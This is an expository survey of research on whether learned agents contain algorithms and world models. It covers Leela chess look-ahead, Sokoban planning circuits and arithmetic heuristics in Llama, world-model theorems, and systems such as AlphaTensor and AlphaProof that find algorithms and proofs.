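The rook's move to h4 is the third move, counting both players' moves. Replacing the numbers for the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The first move's destination and the changed square also mattered, as expected. Replacing the numbers for the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

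The team also found an attention head in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. A single number controls this link, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When the team set this number to zero, the right move's log odds dropped by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

Other heads connect squares that are a rook's, bishop's or knight's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, the team blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square the rook moved to, and did the same for bishop and knight moves. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for the wrong piece had little effect. This is the best evidence that the network computes what a piece would do on a square it has not yet reached, because a network that had only recognised a familiar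 sacrifice would hardly need that information.

Finally, a simple probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They studied difficult puzzles that had one clear best line and that the network had solved. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The network had learned by imitating the results of an earlier Leela's tree search, so its training favoured any internal procedure that gave the same answers as looking ahead.

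### Longer sequences and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the player's next two moves, the fifth and seventh in the sequence. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. Probes could still detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks it is close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

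The results depended heavily on the kind of position. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect. This unevenness suggests that the network uses a collection of special methods. But the same head responded to the same arrangement of squares in moves one to three and in moves three to five, which would be unlikely if the network had memorised a separate trick for each depth.

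Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly divided between two good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. The network therefore represents more than one line, and these representations affect which line it chooses. That is closer to a search than anything Jenner and colleagues had tested, but Cruz found no significant direct role for the opponent's replies, which any ordinary chess search has to consider. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

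### Right answers that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined the same network's failures and found that in many of them the network started with the right answer.

To see which move the network favoured at each layer, they cancelled the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities. In one puzzle, the favoured move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and became the winning knight sacrifice only at the last layer. Play improved with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the middle ones had ratings of around 1,000, the second to last 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

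In other puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% ended in checkmate. Forgetting is less common in ordinary puzzles, since the network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000.

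An early layer could rank the right move first by chance, especially if it tends to rank checks highly, because the winning move was a check in 76.9% of forgotten puzzles. The team therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and found much the same pattern as in the solved ones. The probe identified the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. The team also cut the link between the third and first moves in forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second to last layer still ranked the right move first. In 29.9% of these, the right move was no longer ranked first after the cut. Look-ahead through this link was therefore decisive in a substantial minority of these cases. In the others, the right answer may have depended on other links or on simpler cues.

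The network usually replaced the winning move with a safer one. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's handwritten concepts to measure what each layer's top-ranked moves had in common, and found that the late layers put more weight on the player's own safety and less on attack. When they shifted the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

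This shows that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the figure probably overstates how many it explains. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so almost any push towards aggression should help. In the general set, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no right answer to recover. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, compared with 519 that it newly solved.

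*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. White could mate in one move with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a safer pawn capture 35.8%. When the team removed a white pawn on g2 that had no part in the mate, the mating move's probability rose to 91.7%. Switching off the internal feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. The team suggests that the pawn led the network to overrate defence. Their tests of the steps between detecting the pawn and choosing a move had effects of only a few percentage points, so the evidence that the pawn influenced the choice is stronger than the evidence for why it did.

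Leela's preference for safe moves probably came from ordinary positions, where it usually helps. Leela learns to match the results of its tree search, so Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the search also prefers the safe move. They ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network would therefore have received the right answer if these positions had come up in training.

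A network can therefore "have" an algorithm in two senses. It may carry out the algorithm's steps and have them influence its output, as Leela does in many of these puzzles. Or it may do what the algorithm recommends, which Leela doesn't do in the forgotten puzzles.

### Plans in Sokoban

Leela learned from the results of a search. The puzzle game Sokoban can test whether networks learn to plan without this help. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible.

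The agent in these studies uses a design that Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019. The agent learned from reward alone, without being given the rules, a tree search or a separate model of the world. Its network keeps a list of numbers for every square of the grid and runs its three layers three times before each move. It carries these numbers over to the next move, so it can keep working on a level until the level ends.

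Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, from the network's numbers for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some led into an obstacle at first and then changed to go round it, which suggests that the network was evaluating them.

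To test whether the plans caused the behaviour, the team built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, half for the agent to walk and half for it to push a box along. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The team then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

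These levels were simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) intervened in difficult levels, trying to make the agent push a box in each of the three directions it had not chosen. At least one attempt succeeded in 82.5% of cases. The interventions seemed to fail mainly when the new direction would have trapped the box, presumably because the rest of the network's activity still made that push less likely.

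Extra time also improved the plans. When the team made the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions became longer and more accurate during the wait, and the agent solved 4.7% more levels. Without the wait, it tended to fail by pushing the first box too early. The agent sometimes delayed on its own by walking in a circle at the start of a level, although every step lowered its score. Forcing it to wait removed about three quarters of these early circles, so most of them probably served to gain time. Bush and colleagues found that the benefit from extra time appeared together with the plans during training.

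Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and read much of the procedure from the network's weights. The network has 32 numbers per square in each layer, and many of them stand for a direction. A high "right" number on a square means that the network will push a box there to the right. The procedure works roughly as follows.

1. The network puts high numbers next to boxes and targets.
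2. A small set of weights copies a high "right" number to the next square on the right, and similar weights extend paths in the other directions or round corners.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights spread these back along a path that leads nowhere and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on one square, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

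The second step contains part of Sokoban's law of motion, that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. Nobody gave the agent this rule, so reward alone can evidently lead a network to learn part of a law. The design helped, because the network applies the same weights to every square, so a rule learned in one place holds everywhere.

The team tested whether the agent depended on these numbers by repeatedly erasing what the network had stored in them from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 sets of path numbers lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 sets that don't represent paths lowered it by 10.5%. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same kinds of weights.

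The agent was also tested on larger levels, a change of board size that was not tested for Nim. It had trained on 10×10 grids, and its output stage accepts only that size, so in 2024 the researchers replaced that stage with simple probes. The agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It solved winding corridors on grids up to 15×15 but failed on grids of 16×16 and above, however long it waited. The later paper reports that strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. The rule worked on larger grids, but the network could not keep a long path stable until someone who understood the rule adjusted the weights.

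The learned procedure also doesn't match the reward exactly. The agent loses points for each step, so it should prefer short paths, but the path numbers don't record length. The agent usually chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. The team used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

### Arithmetic with many rules of thumb

A network can also do well at a task without learning the simple general procedure that solves it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer questions such as 226 − 68 when they have to give the result at once. These models learned by predicting text, not by reinforcement learning.

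The team copied activity between questions, much as Jenner and colleagues did between boards, to find out which parts of the network affect the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the performance. Many of these neurons each respond to one simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. No single neuron computes 158, but their combined effects raise its probability more than that of any other answer. The team classified 91% of the most important neurons as rules of thumb like these.

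When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on questions with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other questions fell less. In another model, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The mechanism therefore causes the right answers, but it is unreliable. Some answers are wrong because the relevant neurons support the right one too weakly.

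The models were at a disadvantage because they received each number up to about a thousand as a single symbol, while the method that children learn works digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say that models which read separate digits might give a different result. The finding doesn't apply to a model that writes out its working.

Like the arithmetic network, the Sokoban network uses a simple local rule at each step. But it applies its rules repeatedly to their own results, so a path can grow far beyond what one rule covers, whereas each arithmetic neuron contributes only once. Leela's network is in between, since its layers can build on one another but there are only 15 of them, which may be why its look-ahead fades after a few moves.

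### What an intervention can establish

An intervention can show that a network uses a piece of information in the positions tested, but not how often the network relies on it elsewhere or whether something else will outweigh it. Jenner and colleagues' interventions gave similar results in puzzles that Leela solved and in puzzles where it found the answer and then dropped it, so nobody could have predicted from those results which move Leela would play.

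An intervention that is too strong can also produce meaningless behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it made the Sokoban agent act at random. Researchers can help rule this out by comparing the intervention with random patterns of the same strength, and by checking that it produces a specific predicted result, such as a box taking the longer route.

If a network has learned a procedure, that is a reason to expect some of its skill to carry over to situations unlike those in training, as it did on larger Sokoban grids. But habits from familiar situations carry over too, and they prevailed in Leela's forgotten puzzles. Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. Leela's policy network underrated the queen sacrifice in Zhou and Riis's smothered mate, which looked like a missing pattern but could also be a forgotten puzzle. Checking the network's top-ranked move at each layer would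 help to distinguish the two.

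## Theorems on when a successful agent must have a model of its world

Probes and interventions show what goes on inside one network. Some researchers have tried to prove more generally that any agent that succeeds widely enough must have a model of its world, however it was built or trained.

Conant and Ashby summarized their 1970 theorem as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the proof shows only that some best possible regulator always reacts to the same state in the same way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet this condition, though it would hardly be a model of the system. Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, set out to prove a stronger version.

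### Coping with a changed environment

Their theorem is about an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a payoff. They describe the world as a set of variables, some of which directly affect others with certain probabilities. A causal model is a list of these links and probabilities. The theorem depends on four assumptions.

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables on which the payoff depends. A diagnosis usually meets this condition, but a move in a game doesn't.
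- The best decision depends on how the world works, so no single policy is best in every world.
- An experimenter can change any variable in the world, for example by fixing its value, and can also choose at random between such changes. The agent knows what the experimenter has done but gets no new training.
- After every such change, the agent's average payoff is within a small amount δ of the best possible.

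Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions are enough to work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model becomes exact as δ shrinks to zero, but may lack some weaker links when δ is larger. The theorem holds for almost all worlds. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which a variable affects the payoff without ever changing its average.

The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent has to guess, without an examination, whether a patient is infected, and exposure to a virus causes infection with an unknown probability *p*. The experimenter exposes the patient with probability *q* and otherwise makes sure that the patient is healthy. The chance of infection is then *pq*, and a good agent guesses "infected" once *pq* exceeds one half. If it switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. *An Illustrated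 Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains informally why the argument extends to the whole causal network. To control the payoff whatever happens, the agent has to know what affects the payoff, then what affects those causes, and so on.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes. The theorem therefore makes precise the hope that a learner with the right law will cope outside its training conditions. But it assumes success after changes to every variable, and its first assumption excludes nearly all the agents discussed so far, because their actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions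 that affect the environment.

### Reaching many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. Its assumptions are as follows.

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. Every state can lead to every other, and the agent sees the state in full.
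- The agent receives a goal as part of its input, and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history.
- A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. The number of sub-goals in the longest list is the goal's depth.
- For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent succeeds at least 40% of the time.

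Let *P* be the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The same holds for every *s*, *a* and *s*′, so the agent's policy contains an approximate law of motion for the entire environment. The error shrinks as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that fails often.

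This is less knowledge than the causal theorem requires. Suppose two dials on a control panel always move together. An agent that only has to reach goals in this environment can predict both dials without knowing which one causes the other to move, but it would need to know this if it also had to cope with someone jamming one of them.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light with probability 0.3, and we want to find this number by watching an agent that is good at reaching goals. We give the agent a goal that involves pressing the button 100 times. Its first action commits it to one of two ways to succeed, either the light turning on at most *k* times or the light turning on more than *k* times. We repeat this with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

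| *k* | Chance of at most *k* lights | Chance of more than *k* lights | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 37.7% | 62.3% | More than 28 |
| 29 | 46.2% | 53.8% | More than 29 |
| 30 | 54.9% | 45.1% | At most 30 |
| 31 | 63.3% | 36.7% | At most 31 |

A perfect agent switches at *k* = 30, and 30/100 gives the right probability. The proof uses this method, which works because the number of lights follows a binomial distribution. A perfect agent switches at the distribution's median, which is always within one of the average, 100*P*.

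Each try counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching and pressing the button and one for the outcome. The opening commitment adds one more, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. For a perfect agent, the bound is then √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 0.046.

An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late. With δ = 0.5, it can pick the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must therefore switch between 28 and 32, so the estimate is within 0.02 of the true value. The general bound allows an error of up to 0.065.

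Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still worked fairly well. With goals of depth 600, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. But these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment shows that such a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

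### Why one step is not enough

An agent that cares only about the next step can act perfectly without revealing the probability of any outcome. If one button turns on a light 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, an agent that wants the light on presses the first. It would do the same if the figures were 31% and 30%. Its choice shows which button is better, but each probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't narrow this range even if we know the agent's choice for every possible set of target states. Such an agent therefore doesn't need a model of its world, though it may still have one.

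In the longer goals, the agent has to judge the button against a scale set by the numbers of successes. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, found that a lottery with known odds can also provide a scale. The agent chooses between betting on an event and entering the lottery. As the lottery's odds improve, a good agent eventually switches to it, and the odds at which it switches reveal how likely the event is. This works even for an event one step away, so long goals are unnecessary if the agent has something else to compare the probability with.

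### Objections and extensions

The main objection is to the assumption about the failure rate. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions based only on the goal and the current state, it can't keep its failure rate below a fixed δ at every depth. However small its weakness, some goal is long enough to push the failure rate above δ. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which needs success only up to a chosen depth, but giving such an agent ever deeper goals can't make the recovered model arbitrarily accurate.

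Lu and colleagues also argue that real agents succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't matter to them. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. Their error bound is

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ), for δ below one half.

For the button with 100 tries and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.032, compared with 0.048 from the original bound. With δ = 0.3, it gives 0.17 and the original gives 0.055, so it improves on the original only for agents that rarely fail. The published procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't help explore an unknown one.

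Other extensions relax the assumptions about the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. An agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin between the two options every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Nayebi also allows random choices, and requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, which is closer to what anyone could measure.

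The two papers seem to disagree about agents that can't see the full state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Nayebi argues that success no longer guarantees a recoverable law of motion. The results differ because the goals in Cifuentes's proof refer to the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to what the agent sees, the agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

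Nayebi proves instead that such an agent needs memory. If two histories end with the same view but require opposite bets, an agent that treats them alike must get at least one wrong. The hidden-ball tasks in Animal-AI are an example, because the cups look the same wherever the ball went.

### What follows for programs that win games

These theorems don't show that a program has a model just because it wins. The five-heap Nim program won from the normal starting position but chose a losing move in a position that differed by two counters. It had one goal and did not reliably reach it from other positions, so it doesn't meet the assumptions of either theorem. The Atari agents that failed after small changes don't meet them either. They may have had a partial model anyway, but the theorems give no reason to think so. Nayebi points out more generally that success on a set of tasks can require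 an agent to represent only the distinctions that those tasks test.

Another reason board games fit the goal theorem awkwardly is that most positions can't lead to most others. In Nim, for example, removed counters never come back. Starting a new game after each finished one and treating the opponent as part of the environment could get round this. But the theorem requires fixed probabilities, so the opponent would have to stop learning, and in self-play it keeps learning throughout training.

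An agent that meets every assumption need not have a law in the sense of a compact rule. The recovery method estimates each transition probability separately. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 of them, and the proof allows the agent to store them all in a table. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Their theorem also assumes that the environment never changes, so it does not show that the agent could apply the model elsewhere. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers changed environments, but it assumes that the agent copes with them.

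Both theorems show that a successful enough agent must have a model of its world, but neither guarantees that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt suggest that reward across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, which is close to the argument of *Reward is enough*. They add that this incentive may not be enough, because the training data may not contain the information needed to tell what causes what.

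In a game, the recovered model would consist of the rules and the opponent's habits, and a player can know the rules without knowing who is winning. Cifuentes observes that the goals used in the proof have no time limit, so after the opening commitment an agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the right state for the next try. An agent could therefore reach all these goals, and reveal exactly how counters leave the heaps, while playing Nim at random. The theorem's full assumption also includes goals such as winning the next game, and an agent that met it would have to play well. But then the skill at Nim comes from the assumption, and the model recovered in the proof still contains only the rules, without the nim-sum.

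## Learners that write programs and proofs

A program that plays Nim perfectly with any number of heaps fits in a few lines, because most programming languages have a built-in operator, exclusive or, that computes the nim-sum. A learner that output such a program instead of a move would have stated the law of the game, and anyone could check it by reading the program.

For some reinforcement learners, each move is a step of an algorithm or a line of a proof, so a finished game is a general statement that a computer can check. The statement also holds in situations that never came up in training. This is because algorithms and proofs are general, so it is little evidence of what the network has learned.

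### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. If one matrix has the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) and another has the rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*), the top right entry of their product is *af* + *bh*. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications this way, so the whole product takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven. Two of his seven products are *a*(*f* − *h*) and (*a* + *b*)*h*. The *ah* terms cancel when these are added, which leaves *af* + *bh*. Strassen uses each of them again in another entry.

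Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. If we cut large matrices into blocks, and the blocks into smaller blocks, we can use Strassen's method at every level. The work for *n*×*n* matrices then grows like *n*^2.81 instead of *n*³.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply matrices by playing a single-player game, which *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) describes.

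1. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers, *S*₀, that records which products the answer needs. For two-by-two matrices it has 4×4×4 places. A place holds 1 if that entry of the first matrix, times that entry of the second, contributes to that entry of the product, and 0 otherwise.
2. A move consists of three lists of numbers, **u**, **v** and **w**. The first two say which combinations of entries to multiply, and **w** says where in the product to add the result. Strassen's *a*(*f* − *h*) is the move **u** = (1, 0, 0, 0), **v** = (0, 1, 0, −1), **w** = (0, 1, 0, 1).
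3. The program subtracts the move from the board, so that *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ − **u** ⊗ **v** ⊗ **w**. The number at place (*i*, *j*, *k*) falls by *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*w*ₖ.
4. The game ends when the board contains only zeros. Each move costs a point and stands for one multiplication, so the best score belongs to the method with the fewest multiplications.

AlphaTensor's game contains no actual matrices, so AlphaTensor can't do well with a method that works only for familiar ones, unlike the five-heap Nim program, which did well on familiar positions alone. A board of zeros proves that the method works for every pair of matrices of the given size.

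AlphaTensor learned with a version of AlphaZero's loop. It also practised on solved examples, which can be generated without solving anything. *OpenTensor* (Sun and Li, 2024), a reproduction of the system, explains that adding up randomly chosen moves gives a board whose solution is already known. AlphaTensor had no human text or algorithms to copy. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it rediscovered Strassen's method and the best method known for three-by-three matrices, which takes 23 multiplications. Combining its methods for small matrices also gave improvements for more than 70 larger sizes.

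AlphaTensor's best-known result is a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications. Using Strassen's method twice takes 49. The 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The table shows later results, with the exponent that each method gives for large matrices.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Works for | Multiplications | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
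| School method | All numbers | 64 | 3 |
| Strassen, 1969 | All numbers | 49 | 2.81 |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | 47 | 2.78 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Complex numbers | 48 | 2.79 |
| Dumas and Pernet, 2025 | Nearly all kinds of arithmetic, but not modulo 2 | 48 | 2.79 |

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, has language models write and revise programs, so it did draw on human text. Dumas and Pernet later found a version of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method that needs only fractions, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025).

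Each of AlphaTensor's games covers one size of matrix, so the laws it found are narrow. It came closest to a rule for all sizes with skew-symmetric matrices, in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs. AlphaTensor found fast ways to multiply small skew-symmetric matrices by a list of numbers. DeepMind's researchers saw the pattern in these methods, generalized it to *n* × *n* matrices, and proved that it works for every *n*, with about *n*²/2 multiplications instead of *n*².

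The general law for ordinary matrices came from OpenAI in 2026. Decades earlier, mathematicians had pushed the exponent below 2.38 with methods too slow for real use, but progress after that was very slow. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) records what followed. Google DeepMind reached 2.37117 in August, and in October OpenAI's model proved that 2.25 is possible. In November OpenAI proved that any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so the exponent can't go lower. For four-by-four matrices that minimum is only about 11, so the record of 48 multiplications could still fall.

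### Proofs as games

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Proving a theorem in Lean, for example that the sum of two even numbers is even, resembles a game.

1. The starting position lists what the player may assume and what remains to prove.
2. The first move writes *m* as *a* + *a* and *n* as *b* + *b*. Lean accepts this, and the player now has to find a number *r* for which *a* + *a* + *b* + *b* = *r* + *r*.
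3. The next move offers *a* + *b* as *r*. That leaves an equation which a standard command can finish.
4. The player wins when nothing remains to prove. Lean rejects any line that doesn't follow, so a wrong proof can't win.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that plays this game with a network and a tree search. The network suggests lines and estimates how much work is left. The team used a version of the language model Gemini to translate about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements for practice. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes. A bad translation did little harm, because it still gave AlphaProof a precise statement to work on. For the hardest problems, the system also generated many variants and trained on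 those before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored as high as a silver medallist. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that people translated the problems into Lean by hand and that some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants have. The team acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problems in a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

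AlphaProof could not earn its training reward through a lucky guess or a weak opponent, which is a great advantage over self-play in Nim. But the network had first trained on code, mathematical writing and human proofs in Lean, whose library defines "even", "prime" and thousands of other concepts. The question also usually includes the theorem, so AlphaProof doesn't have to discover the law, only a proof of it, which may need clever intermediate steps.

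### A rule for learning

People designed the rules by which PPO, DQN and the other agents in this field use experience to improve their play. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present DiscoRL, a system that learns such a rule.

1. Many agents play different games. Besides choosing moves, each agent outputs extra predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance.
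2. A separate network, which acts as the learning rule, receives the agents' choices, predictions and rewards. It sets targets for what the agents should have chosen and predicted.
3. The agents move towards these targets and play on.
4. The training procedure then adjusts the rule so that agents who learn from it collect more reward.

The rule developed on 57 Atari games gave agents a typical score of 13.86 on those games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. It beat the hand-designed rules there and on ProcGen, a set of computer-generated games not used to develop it, and it also transferred to NetHack. A second version, developed on 103 environments, did better, much as CoinRun agents improved when the coin's position varied. The unnamed predictions anticipated large rewards and how uncertain the agent would soon be about its moves.

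This is good evidence that reward can produce something general without human examples. However, only the way of learning transfers, so each agent still has to learn the new game. An agent trained on Pong with this rule could still follow the wrong paddle. Because the rule consists of a network's weights, nobody can check it the way they would check a proof, and the only way to find out whether it works on another game is to try it.

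### Points one unit apart

Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. On a grid of whole-number points, every point far enough from the edge has twelve others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these distances one unit. Distance 65 gives 36 such points, and well-chosen larger distances give more, but the number grows extremely slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

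In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with an arrangement that beats the limit for one particular ε. The gain is tiny, with ε at about 10⁻³⁸ according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, so doubling the number of points gives about one per cent more than double the pairs. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the original result the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

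The grid's points correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1, and a natural way to improve on the grid is to use a richer number system. Sawin explains in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* that taking larger and larger pieces of one such system only leads back to Erdős's limit. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer systems. Number theorists had used the tools this required for decades, but hardly anyone expected them to help with a problem about points in the plane.

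The model applied abstractions to problems far from those for which people had developed them, whereas A3C could not play Breakout well when the paddle was shifted by a few pixels. But number theorists had already written these abstractions down, so the model did not have to discover them through reward.

### A new code and a faster algorithm

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1, *x*₂ − *x*₃ = 2 and *x*₁ − *x*₃ = 4, in arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*. These three can't all hold, since the first two make *x*₁ − *x*₃ equal to 3. If all the equations in a list can hold together, finding a solution is easy, because one value determines the next. The conjecture is that if only 99% can hold together, even satisfying 1% of them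 is NP-hard for some large enough *p*. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as thousands of others for which nobody knows a fast method.

Such a proof has to translate a problem already known to be hard into equations of this kind. It represents each value of the original problem as a very long table, and the equations compare pairs of entries. A genuine table should pass almost every comparison, and any table that passes even a few should contain some information about a genuine value. The system for writing the tables is called a code. Earlier attempts relied on two codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and did not succeed.

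Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes her first reaction, which was that the proof invents a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. By the end of October, after studying it with other experts and GPT-6 Astra, she was calling the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test", which sounds more familiar but no less new. According to Aaronson's summary, her later public lecture explains how the new tree-based code gets around the limitations of both earlier codes.

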